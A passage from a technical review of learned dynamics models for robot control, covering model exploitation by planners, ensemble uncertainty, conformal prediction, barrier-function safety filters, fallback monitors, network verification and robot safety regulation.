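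The accuracy claims also need scrutiny because some of the baselines may be weak. The textbook equations in the industrial-robot test used the manufacturer's masses without refitting them, and Trinh and colleagues cite an earlier study of a KUKA arm in which equations with fitted parameters clearly beat both MLPs and Lagrangian networks. Dou and colleagues report a force error of 0.12 N for their transformer and 0.66 N for the best classical estimator, even though the classical methods received the arm's true positions. But those methods assumed that torque rises in proportion to current, and the fitted slope was negative on two joints, which contradicts that assumption. In the soft-arm study, the weak baseline may be the transformer.

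The time spent on data and training also belongs in the comparison. If preparing a learned model takes P seconds, and one policy takes t_sim seconds to train in the simulator and t_net in the network, the learned model saves time only after

n = P / (t_sim − t_net)

policies. With FlashNeRD, a full training run took 79 seconds instead of 256. If generating the data and training the network took five hours, an engineer would have to train about 100 policies for the same robot to break even.

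## What goes wrong when a controller optimises against a flawed model?

A planner, or a policy in training, searches for the actions that its model scores highest. If the model overrates some bad actions, the search tends to find them. Researchers call this model exploitation, and it explains how a model with a small average error can still produce a controller that fails.

### The best of many noisy predictions

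Suppose a cart-pole planner compares N action sequences, each of which would really earn 20 points. The model's score for each one is off by a random amount with a standard deviation σ of 1 point. The scores are right on average, but the planner acts on the highest one, which exceeds the true value by an expected amount of at most

σ√(2 ln N)

| Candidates | Expected score of the best-looking one | True score |
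|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| 10 | 21.5 | 20 |
| 100 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 23.2 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 23.9 | 20 |

In this example the planner is too optimistic but loses nothing, because every choice is equally good. It can lose points when the model is less accurate for some actions than for others. Suppose 990 of 1,000 sequences resemble the training data, earn 20 points and have σ = 0.5. The other ten shake the cart harder than any sequence in the training data, earn only 15 points and have σ = 5. The highest predicted score is then about 21.6 on average among the familiar sequences and about 22.7 among the unfamiliar ones. The planner picks an unfamiliar sequence about six times in ten, although these make up 1 percent of the candidates and all earn fewer points.

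In a real network, similar actions get similar errors, so 1,000 candidates offer fewer than 1,000 independent chances of a lucky score. But most planners also search near the best sequence found so far, which draws them further into regions where the model overestimates the score. Training a policy gives even more opportunities to exploit the model's errors. In the Robotic World Model, Li and colleagues ran 4,096 imagined robots for 100 steps in each of up to 2,500 rounds, for a total of up to about a billion steps.

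*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if one policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real system. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible policies is large. Even reversing the order of two almost equal policies counts, so the proof doesn't show how much reward a controller would lose. For a looser definition, the paper derives a horizon within which a controller can avoid exploitation.

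*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) measures this effect in planners that use models with compressed states. One planner, the cross-entropy method, samples action sequences, keeps the best and samples again around them. Sometimes an early round found a plan that would have worked, but further optimisation replaced it with one that scored better under the model and failed in practice. Depending on the set-up, the final plan after 30 rounds failed on 7 to 52 percent of the problems that a plan from at least one round had solved. Clipping the actions to a limited range prevented only some of these failures.

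### Objective mismatch

Exploitation is one reason why a more accurate model need not give better control. Another is that training and control pursue different goals:

training: maximise Σ log p(s′ | s, a)

control: maximise Σ r(s, a)

A dynamics model is trained to give high probability to the recorded next state, whereas the controller that uses it tries to maximise reward. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, named this difference objective mismatch. Training scores the model on every recorded state, whether or not the task depends on it. For example, a small model that learns from images may predict the background well and miss a small moving object, because the background fills more pixels (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

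Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 models of a cart-pole and 2,400 of a half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and measured the reward a planner earned with each. The planner tended to earn more with models that had a higher likelihood on expert motion, though with a lot of scatter. When they scored the models on data from the whole state space, there was no clear trend. In a separate test, the cart-pole controller got worse as the model trained further, while the model's error on held-out data was still falling.

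In one experiment, researchers used an optimiser to alter a cart-pole model, aiming to lower the planner's reward without lowering the model's likelihood. The optimiser changed only the network's last layer, about 1 percent of its parameters. The reward fell from 176 to 98, and the likelihood rose slightly. Two models with nearly the same likelihood can therefore differ greatly in control performance, but the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces a model this bad.

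A later survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also reports that a model's predictive accuracy is often uncorrelated with the quality of the chosen actions. On real hardware, the bicycle model predicted the motion of a box-towing car better than AnyCar but steered it worse. Similarly, the smooth networks of Moore and colleagues predicted a walking robot's motion less accurately than standard networks but controlled it much better.

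In RoboJEPA, however, rollout error predicted planning success well across models of very different sizes. Lambert's results on expert motion also showed some correlation. Prediction error thus seems a fair guide to control performance when researchers measure it over whole rollouts, on the states a good controller visits, and compare models that differ a lot. It is a poor guide for choosing between two models that are almost equally accurate.

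Lambert and colleagues tried giving more weight to training examples near the best trajectory:

weight = c · e^(−d)

where d is the distance from that trajectory and c a constant. The planner then learned the cart-pole task from less data, but the results varied more with large datasets. The method also requires knowing the best trajectory in advance. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, instead trained the model and the policy on one shared objective. A classifier learns to tell real transitions (steps from one state to the next) from predicted ones, and the policy learns to avoid states where the predictions look unrealistic. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* also adapts the model along with the policy, so that the policy has to do well even under an unfavourable model. Its tests used simulated bodies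 and fusion reactors, not real robots.

### Ensembles

The standard way to estimate where a model is wrong is to train several networks on the same task and compare their predictions. Where data is plentiful, the networks should agree. Where it is scarce, nothing forces them to, so they should differ. A common measure of disagreement among B networks with predictions μ₁ to μ_B and mean μ̄ is

u = √( (1/B) Σ_b ‖μ_b − μ̄‖² )

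Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, built the planner PETS on this idea. Each network outputs a probability distribution over the next state, which captures randomness in the system itself. The differences between networks capture what the model hasn't learned. As *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) describes, the planner evaluates a candidate sequence by following many simulated copies of the system, called particles:

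1. Start all P particles in the current state.
2. For each particle, draw a next state at random from a network's predicted distribution.
3. Repeat for every action in the sequence.
4. Average the total reward over the particles.

The score is therefore

score(a₁ … a_H) = (1/P) Σₚ Σₕ r(sₕ⁽ᵖ⁾, aₕ)

A sequence that scores well under only one network gets a mediocre average. In the earlier example, averaging five networks with independent errors would reduce σ for the unfamiliar sequences from 5 to 2.2 points, and the planner would choose one of them only about one time in 20. On the half-cheetah, PETS needed 8 times fewer samples than Soft Actor-Critic and 125 times fewer than PPO, two methods that learn without a model. PETS averages over uncertain actions rather than rejecting them, and the average is still wrong if the networks err in the same direction.

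### Short rollouts from real states

Short rollouts can also reduce how much a policy exploits a model, because they give it less time to move away from familiar states. *When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) introduced model-based policy optimization (MBPO), which starts many short rollouts from recorded states. Under the error bound used earlier (ε = 0.001 and L = 1.05), the state error is at most 0.0055 after five steps and 2.6 after 100.

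The first theoretical analysis in "When to Trust Your Model", which introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO), suggested that the model was never worth using because its worst-case errors always outweighed the benefit. Adding a measurement of how well the model generalises to new policies gave a more useful result. In practice, MBPO learned from less data than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free methods.

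Short rollouts work less well when the dataset is fixed. If the policy learns to move differently from the robot in the recordings, few recorded states will resemble the ones it reaches, and there will be no new recordings to correct the model. Walking policies may also need longer rollouts. In the slippery-floor simulations of Dai and colleagues, 100-step rollouts gave slightly better policies than 10-step ones.

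### Charging the policy for uncertainty

Another defence subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the model is unsure:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example with 1,000 sequences, if u is the standard deviation of each score's error and λ is 1, the familiar sequences lose 0.5 points and the unfamiliar ones lose 5. The planner then picks an unfamiliar sequence about one time in eight instead of six times in ten. The penalty would also take 5 points from an unfamiliar sequence that was actually excellent.

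*MOPO* (2020), which introduced this penalty for learning from fixed datasets, proves a guarantee. If η(π) is the true reward of policy π and ε_u(π) the uncertainty that π accumulates in the model, the learned policy π̂ satisfies

η(π̂) ≥ max over π of [η(π) − 2λ ε_u(π)]

The learned policy is thus nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is reliable. The proof requires the uncertainty estimate u, suitably scaled, to be at least as large as the model's real error, which an ensemble's disagreement doesn't guarantee. In tests reported by *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), penalties based on such disagreement were good at detecting wrong predictions but less accurate at detecting states far from the training data. The results can differ because a model sometimes predicts accurately in those distant states.

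### The penalty on real robots

Li, Krause and Hutter (2025) tested the penalty on the ANYmal D and Unitree G1 robots in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, the later version of their *Offline Robotic World Model*. The network is again a GRU, not a transformer. It feeds five small output networks, or heads, that each predict the next state. The model uses the mean of these five predictions as its prediction and their spread as u. The policy trains with PPO on 100-step rollouts and never collects new data.

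The table shows what happened at three strengths of the penalty.

| λ | Inside the model | On the real robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | High reward | Unstable gaits, frequent collisions or no walking at all |
| 1.0 | Reward rises steadily | Stable walking |
| 2.0 | Policy stays where uncertainty is low | Standing still or small, ineffective movements |

The researchers attribute the hardware collisions at λ = 0.2 to the policy exploiting its dynamics model, but they don't report how many falls or collisions occurred. The range of good values is narrow, since 0.5 was already too small and 2.0 too large in their evaluations. An engineer can't detect a bad choice from the reward inside the model, so choosing λ still requires some trials outside it, even when the policy is trained only on existing data.

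In simulation, the same method without a penalty led to falls and collisions on both walking robots. Omitting the penalty did less harm on a reaching task with a Franka arm when the recordings covered the task well.

For the main hardware comparison, Li and colleagues trained on a million time steps and varied how many came from the real ANYmal D. The simulated steps came from many stages of a policy's training, so they included clumsy motion. For the real steps, the robot walked by itself inside a virtual boundary and produced about 200,000 steps per hour.

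| Training data or comparison policy | Normalised score on the robot |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 simulated steps | 0.82 ± 0.02 |
| 800,000 simulated, 200,000 real | 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| 600,000 simulated, 400,000 real | 0.78 ± 0.02 |
| 400,000 simulated, 600,000 real | 0.59 ± 0.04 |
| Policy that collected the data | 0.79 ± 0.02 |
| Policy trained by PPO in a tuned simulator | 0.88 ± 0.01 |

The best mixture of simulated and real steps slightly outperformed the policy trained only in the tuned simulator. Replacing more simulated steps with real ones made the result worse, because the real recordings contained few falls or near-falls. A policy can't learn to avoid falls from a model trained without examples of them, and the penalty did not make up for the missing data.

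### Disagreement of the wrong size

Singh, who rebuilt the Robotic World Model, also tested its successor's disagreement-based uncertainty estimates on recordings of ANYmal walking on flat ground. The estimates ranked errors well. Their rank correlation with the true error was 0.90 over 100 steps, where 1 means that the estimates and the errors put every prediction in the same order.

The spread was too small, however. The true value should lie within one standard deviation of the prediction 68 percent of the time, but at step 100 it lay within one spread only 4.6 percent of the time. To be correct, the spread would have to be multiplied by 6.6 at the first step and by 31 at step 100. A larger λ can make up for a constant factor but not for one that grows along the rollout, so the penalty may be too weak for errors that build up late. Singh did not train a policy, so the effect on walking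 is unknown.

The five predictions stay close together partly because each member shares 89 percent of its parameters with the others. The program also feeds the average of the five predictions back to all of them, which removes their differences at every step. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, the 4.6 percent rose to 33 percent. Five fully separate networks brought the spread closer to the error by a factor of 1.8 but had 3.5 times as many parameters.

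Each head also estimates how random the system is, by outputting a standard deviation σ along with its prediction μ. In the released code, this estimate shrinks towards zero whatever the data look like. The training loss is the squared error of a random draw from the predicted distribution, and for a true value y its average is

(μ − y)² + σ²

The network can always lower this loss by making σ smaller. The penalty doesn't use σ, so this flaw does not affect the policy.

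### When every network makes the same mistake

Write each network's prediction as the truth plus an error c that all the networks share and an error d_b of its own:

μ_b = s + c + d_b

Subtracting the mean prediction cancels the error c that all five networks share, so their disagreement u depends only on their individual errors d_b. If all five were trained only on firm ground, they may all predict a firm foothold on ice, and u will be small even though the prediction is wrong.

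Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this with three copies of the transformer from DINO-WM, which predicts compressed camera images. The simulated task, Push-T, is to push a T-shaped block across a tabletop. They changed the physics partway through 200 rollouts and compared each with an otherwise identical rollout without the change. The table shows the factor by which three quantities changed. Surprise is the gap between the prediction and the image that then arrived.

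| Change | Error in the block's position | Disagreement | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor | 2.79 | 0.77 | 2.08 |
| Higher friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 | 1.30 |
| Sudden shove of the block | 11.2 | 1.00 | 5.08 |

On the slippery floor, the error almost tripled while the disagreement fell. An alarm set to go off in 5 percent of normal rollouts went off in only 2 percent of slippery ones. A change in lighting, which has no effect on the motion, raised the disagreement by 13 percent, more than any of the physical changes. A planner that relied on the disagreement would have treated its predictions as most reliable on the slippery floor, where they had become much worse.

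The transformer received three past frames, enough to show that the block was sliding. Khan and Šiljak replaced the two earlier frames with copies of the latest one, which removed all visible motion, and the predictions hardly changed. In the training data the block moved only while the pusher touched it, and the friction never varied, so the network could fit the data without using the block's motion. Because all the networks in the ensemble ignored this evidence, they argue that a more varied ensemble would not help. Training on varied friction probably would help, but only with differences in friction.

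Under normal conditions, the rank correlation between disagreement and position error was 0.56 one step ahead, but it fell to 0.22 by step 15 of a rollout. *Biased Dreams* (2026) finds a related problem in recurrent models with compressed states. In long rollouts, disagreement stops tracking the accumulated error, and the model overestimates the reward.

Khan and Šiljak tested only one simulated task and one ensemble of three networks, each trained for about 5 percent as many steps as the original model. They did confirm that the original model ignores the block's motion. Their results and Singh's suggest that disagreement indicates fairly well which familiar situations are difficult but is poor at detecting changed physics.

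Surprise reacted to every change in the table, but only after the robot had acted. It can trigger an alarm during use, but a planner can't use it to decide which imagined future to distrust. In *How Uncertain Is My Action?* (2026), such an alarm detected every altered condition tested with a DINO-WM model and raised no false alarms on held-out normal runs.

### What uncertainty costs with a transformer

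NeRD and its faster successor FlashNeRD output one prediction with no estimate of its reliability. The simplest remedy is to train an ensemble of five networks. FlashNeRD's reported timings give a rough estimate of the extra computing time. It takes 18.3 milliseconds less per simulation step than NeRD and 579 seconds less per training run, which implies about 32,000 steps in a run. Four more networks at 1.3 milliseconds each would add about 165 seconds to the 79-second run if they ran one after another. The total would be about 245 seconds, compared with 256 seconds for MuJoCo Warp, so the ensemble would lose nearly all of FlashNeRD's speed advantage.

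Five heads on one shared transformer would need far less compute, but their errors would be as closely correlated as those Singh measured. A diffusion model can represent uncertainty by generating several different futures, but those Moroncelli and colleagues tested took about a hundred times as long per prediction as an ordinary transformer.

The extra computation matters less for a policy, which doesn't use the model after training, than for a planner. The Go2 planner of Levy and colleagues evaluates about 3,600 action sequences in 20 milliseconds with one small transformer. If it ran five of them one after another, it could evaluate roughly 700 in the same time.

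## How can a learned dynamics model be checked and its failures contained?

A penalty based on an ensemble's disagreement does little when all the networks make the same mistake. Before using a learned model to control a robot, an engineer therefore has to measure how large its errors can be, and limit the damage when they are larger than measured.

### What an average error hides

Suppose a model predicts the path of a robot arm's hand over the next second, with a mean error of 1 cm on 1,000 test movements. It could be off by about 1 cm every time, or by 0.5 cm in 990 movements and 50 cm in the other ten. A planner that keeps the hand at least 5 cm from every obstacle is safe in the first case but not in the second. Moore and colleagues' model of a walking robot showed the second pattern.

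Prediction errors are also more dangerous when they come in a row, even if the average error is the same. Suppose 25 of 2,500 predictions are badly wrong. A planner that measures the state every 20 milliseconds can usually correct each mistake at the next step if the mistakes are scattered. But if they come in a row because the robot has stepped onto ice, the planner is wrong for half a second, which is long enough for the robot to fall.

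Test data also contain few dangerous states. A robot that walks well produces thousands of steady strides and hardly any near-falls, so a model could be wrong about every near-fall and its average error would barely change. Zhang and Negrut's arm likewise missed targets only where training data were scarce. An engineer should therefore check the largest error in each rollout and evaluate near-falls separately.

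### Conformal prediction for a whole trajectory

Conformal prediction uses held-out recordings to draw a region around each new prediction that contains the true outcome with a chosen probability. It treats the model as a black box, so it works for a transformer of any size. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) combines it with model predictive control to steer a simulated car through an intersection full of pedestrians.

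Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the standard procedure. For the robot arm, with a 95 percent region, it works like this:

1. Freeze the model and record 99 movements that it did not train on.
2. Predict each movement from its start, and note the largest error at any time step, s = max over t of ‖ŷ(t) − y(t)‖.
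3. Sort the 99 values from smallest to largest.
4. Take the value in position k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where N is the number of recordings, α the accepted failure rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. Here k = 100 × 0.95 = 95.
5. If the 95th value is 4 cm, draw a tube with a radius of 4 cm around every new predicted path.

If a new movement comes from the same conditions as the 99 recorded ones, its largest error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when the largest errors of all the movements are ranked together. The chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest recorded value is therefore at least 95 percent, whatever the distribution of the errors. If that value is 4 cm, the planner adds 4 cm to the clearance it keeps from obstacles.

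Using the largest error in each movement makes the tube hold for all time steps at once. If each of 50 steps had its own 95 percent region instead, many more than 5 percent of movements could leave at least one region. To keep the sum of the failure rates at 5 percent, each region would need to hold 99.9 percent of the time.

Such high probabilities require a lot of data. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (2024) notes that the region is finite only if k is no larger than N. A 95 percent region therefore needs at least 19 recordings, and a 99.9 percent region needs at least 999.

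The 95 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets that the engineer might have collected, and an unlucky set gives a tube that is too narrow. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a stricter version that replaces α with

ᾱ = α − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

and takes the value in position ⌈N(1 − ᾱ)⌉, where δ is the accepted chance of a misleading calibration set. To be 99 percent sure of 95 percent coverage, an engineer needs at least 922 recordings.

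Neither version guarantees coverage of dangerous states in particular. If 2 percent of movements are near-falls, a 95 percent tube could miss all of them and still meet its guarantee. To get a guarantee for near-falls, an engineer has to record enough of them to calibrate a separate region.

### When the controller changes its own data

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability: swapping the recordings and the new movement would not change any probabilities. A new controller breaks this assumption because it takes the robot to different states. With a learned dynamics model, this shift is likely to be harmful because of model exploitation.

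Most research on this problem concerns people or vehicles that react to the robot. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes a controller that adds a conformal safety margin to its plans. Other agents respond to the controller's new behaviour, so the data used to calculate the margin no longer matches how they act. The paper's goal is a margin that remains correct after everyone has adapted to it.

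Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues change the policy in stages and widen the region to cover each change. They start with a region that is certainly wide enough, such as 2 metres around a pedestrian's predicted path. They run the resulting policy, record what happens, and calibrate a new radius q. The radius for the next policy is then

r = q + β · ‖π_new − π_old‖

where the last term is the largest change in the car's commands and β limits how far the pedestrian's path can shift per unit of that change. If q is 0.5 metres, β is 0.8 and the commands change by at most 0.25, the new radius is 0.7 metres. The researchers prove that each policy is safe with the chosen probability, and they give conditions under which the process settles. They tested it on a car near a pedestrian and on a quadcopter.

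The weak point is β, which depends on the planning horizon and on how strongly the system magnifies small differences. For a falling pole, β would grow with the horizon much as the bound on rollout error does, and the region could soon become too wide to use.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) compares other remedies. One gives more weight to recordings that the new policy would be more likely to produce. This requires the ratio between a recording's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one, which is hard to evaluate when the state has many dimensions, according to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026). Another adjusts the region while the robot runs to keep the long-run failure rate on target. A 5 percent target would allow 500 failures in 10,000 steps, even if they all came in a row during a single fall.

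### Barrier functions with a margin for model error

A safety filter sits between a controller and the robot and changes a command only when it would be dangerous. Many filters use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a robot near a wall, h can be the distance to the wall. At every step, the filter picks the command closest to the controller's own that satisfies

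h(next state) ≥ γ · h(current state)

where γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the robot may use up at most a tenth of the remaining distance in one step, which is 10 cm at 1 metre from the wall and 1 cm at 10 cm. It slows down as it approaches and never reaches the wall.

This works only if the predicted next state is correct. If the prediction of h can be wrong by up to e, the filter has to require

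h(predicted next state) − e ≥ γ · h(current state)

With e = 2 cm, a robot 1 metre from the wall may move 8 cm closer. At 20 cm from the wall it may move no closer, since standing still just satisfies the condition. In general, the robot stops at a distance of e/(1 − γ), so a less accurate model keeps it further from obstacles.

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELD*, tested a learned margin on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. They left the walking controller alone and filtered only the velocity commands sent to it. A simple model assumes that the robot moves exactly as commanded. A small generative network, not a transformer, learns how the real motion differs, using about six minutes of walking data per controller and the last four states and commands as input. The filter then requires

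h(x̂) − (c/2) · v ≥ γ · h(x)

Here x is the current position, x̂ is the average predicted next position, v is the variance of the prediction error in the direction of the obstacle, and c is a limit on how sharply h curves. The margin therefore grows when the robot's motion towards the obstacle becomes less predictable.

The filter ran 100 times per second on the G1, which had to walk past obstacles without touching them. Without a filter, the robot touched an obstacle because it did not follow its planned path exactly. With an ordinary barrier filter, it either hit the obstacle or took almost twice as long to reach the goal, depending on how cautious the filter was. With the learned margin, it got past without contact. Outdoors, it avoided people even when an operator steered it straight at them. Yang and colleagues do not report how many trials they ran, so the tests don't establish a failure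 rate.

The theory gives a probability of staying safe only for short blocks of steps. In the simulations of Yang and colleagues, a block was ten steps and a run was 2,000. If each block has at most a 0.1 percent chance of failure, the whole run is guaranteed only to have at most a 20 percent chance. Observed violations stayed well below the target. The proof also covers only a single obstacle and a robot that stays upright, so it does not rule out the G1 falling.

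Safety filters also need a margin for measurement error. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (2026) tested each method in ten hardware trials on a Unitree Go2, with the robot's estimate of its own position shifted by 15 cm on top of its natural drift. An ordinary filter steered the robot into an obstacle, while a filter with a learned margin accounted for the error.

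Where the learned model enters the filter also matters. *V-OCBF* (2025) trains the barrier function itself from recorded data and compares three set-ups over 500 runs of a simulated ground vehicle.

| Use of the learned dynamics model | Safety score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (true dynamics) | 99.52 | 55.91 |
| To choose commands in the filter | 98.28 | 54.93 |
| To train the barrier and choose commands | 94.64 | 46.40 |

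Using the model for one-step predictions worsened results only slightly, but training the barrier through it worsened them much more, probably because the model's errors then affected which states counted as safe.

A margin can also adapt during use. *Neural Barriers* (2026) learns the difference between predicted and measured motion while the machine runs, and uses conformal prediction to set the margin. In physical tests in wind, an adaptive filter with a less accurate model of the wind's effect broke the safety limits when conditions changed sharply. The pretrained version of the new method stayed safe and passed closer to the obstacles than a filter designed for the worst case.

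### Fallback controllers

If the model is wrong by more than its margin, the filter no longer protects the robot. For this case, a monitor checks for signs of failure and switches the robot to a simpler or more cautious fallback controller when one appears.

A direct sign of model error is the gap between a prediction and the measurement that follows, which is the surprise that Khan and Šiljak measured. The conformal procedure can set the gap size that triggers an alarm. If the largest gap is recorded in each of 99 normal runs and the threshold is the 95th smallest of these, at most about one normal run in 20 should cause a false alarm. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) combines conformal regions for familiar conditions with a fallback for unfamiliar ones.

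A monitor can also check a prediction before the robot acts on it. *Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (2026) distinguishes several warning signs. A predicted joint speed above the motor's maximum is impossible. An unusually large jump between two steps is only suspicious, because a real impact can cause one. If a second learned model disagrees with the first, at least one is wrong.

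A robot arm's fallback can be to brake and hold still, but a walking robot that stops abruptly may fall over. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) trains a network to predict whether a humanoid can stop safely from its current state. The network learned from 40 trajectories and still worked when the researchers changed the joint damping and motor response, but it was much less reliable when they changed the ground friction. On very grippy ground, the feet cannot slide slightly to absorb the motion, so hard braking tips the robot over the edge of its feet. A fallback therefore needs testing under the same unusual conditions as the controller it replaces.

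*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) switches to a separate balancing policy, instead of stopping, when a network predicts that the robot can no longer recover or when the network is too uncertain. Its monitor intervened least often and had the lowest failure rates of those compared. It raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking or after gentle pushes. Under the strongest pushes, the torso hit the ground an average of 0.58 seconds after a confident prediction of a fall. That gives a controller acting every 20 milliseconds about 29 steps, which may be enough to soften the fall. These figures appear to come from simulations with randomised physics. The paper predicts fewer failures on a physical robot but does not measure this.

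### Proving that a network is safe

Tests cover only the cases that someone tried. Formal verification aims to prove that no starting state in a given set leads to failure. For a cart-pole with a neural policy, the proof proceeds as follows:

1. Choose a set of starting states, such as all those within 0.1 radians of upright.
2. Compute a set that contains every push the network could output for them.
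3. Compute a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Repeat for the whole horizon, and check that no set includes a fallen pole.

The computed sets are usually too large, and the excess grows with each step. Suppose the angle θ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the policy outputs u = −10θ, and the next angle is θ + 0.05u. The true next angle is 0.5θ, which lies between −0.05 and 0.05. A simple method that allows any u between −1 and 1, regardless of θ, gives a range from −0.15 to 0.15, so the policy seems to increase the angle when it actually halves it. Better methods keep track of how u depends on θ, but need more computation.

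Many networks use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so a solver can treat each unit as two cases. With 300 units, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) cites a proof that the general problem is NP-complete even for very simple networks, so no known method solves every case quickly. It also cites *Reluplex* (2017), a solver that proved properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units and about 13,000 parameters each. Those proofs covered single outputs rather than whole flights. Benchmarks for whole control loops have mostly used policies with tens to a few hundred units, whereas transformers such as NeRD have millions of parameters.

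Attention adds a difficulty besides the network's size. Each attention weight is an exponential divided by a sum of exponentials, which a solver can't split into a few linear pieces, and the network then multiplies these uncertain weights by uncertain values. Suppose a head averages two values, 10 and 11, and each value's score is known only to lie between −1 and 1. Each weight then lies between 0.12 and 0.88. Bounding the weights separately gives an output between 2.5 and 18.5, but the true range is 10.12 to 10.88 because the weights always add up to one.

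*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) computes such ranges exactly, given limits on the scores, but it does not verify a complete transformer. According to the paper, an earlier exact method applies only to a different form of attention, and nobody has yet shown that methods based on reachable sets work for standard attention at scale.

If a transformer was used only to train a policy, an engineer often doesn't need to verify the transformer, because the robot runs only the policy, which may be small enough to check. But proving that the policy is safe also requires a description of how the robot moves. If the transformer provides that description, the proof shows only that the policy is safe in the learned model, whose errors the policy may have learned to exploit. The proof needs trusted equations instead, with a margin for their error. With MPC, the transformer can't be left out of verification, because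 it runs on the robot along with the search.

### What the rules require

A learned model can propose motions for an industrial robot while a separate, conventional speed or force limit protects people. The main safety standard for these robots is ISO 10218. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an overview of the revised first part, lists the changes since the 2011 edition, including clearer requirements for functional safety (the reliability of parts that prevent injury, such as a speed limiter), two classes of robot with different requirements, a maximum-force test for Class I robots, and cybersecurity rules. This part applies to industrial settings and excludes service robots and household products (ISO, 2025).

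These rules fit balancing robots poorly. An arm with brakes stays still when its power is cut, but a humanoid falls. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, reported that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable when it stands still. BSI, the British standards body, notes that ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of moving around, that the standard for driverless trucks excludes balancing robots, and that the standard for service robots does not apply to factories.

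A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. ISO had sent a draft to committee by June 2026. The standard covers industrial robots that move on legs, wheels or by other means and need active control to stay balanced, but it excludes homes and other non-industrial settings. A second part will cover installing the robots for particular jobs. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, reports in *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* that development began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which points to publication around mid-2028.

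Binding law comes sooner in Europe, where the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It singles out machine-learning systems with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, says an independent body has to assess these systems, so manufacturers can't certify them alone.

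The Machinery Regulation also requires control systems with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct the machine at any time. Safety software must record data on its decisions, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. The law bans changes to settings during a learning phase if they could create a hazard. Machines built for temporary research use in laboratories are exempt, an exemption that probably covers many of the robots in the studies described here.

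The regulation does not define "self-evolving". Cristal Standards (2025) notes that the term might cover only systems that keep learning in use, or also networks that are trained beforehand and then stay fixed. The difference matters for a filter like that of Yang and colleagues, whose error model learns from recordings before use. On the narrower reading, such a filter would not need the outside assessment required for self-evolving systems, as long as its weights stay frozen. A model that a manufacturer keeps fine-tuning on the robot's own motion would much more clearly count as self-evolving.

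In July 2026 the European Union also changed how the Machinery Regulation relates to the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence. Under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the AI Act's detailed requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. Instead, the European Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until standards for AI exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act to show that they comply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) confirms that the January 2027 date has not changed, so the rules on self-evolving safety functions take effect first.
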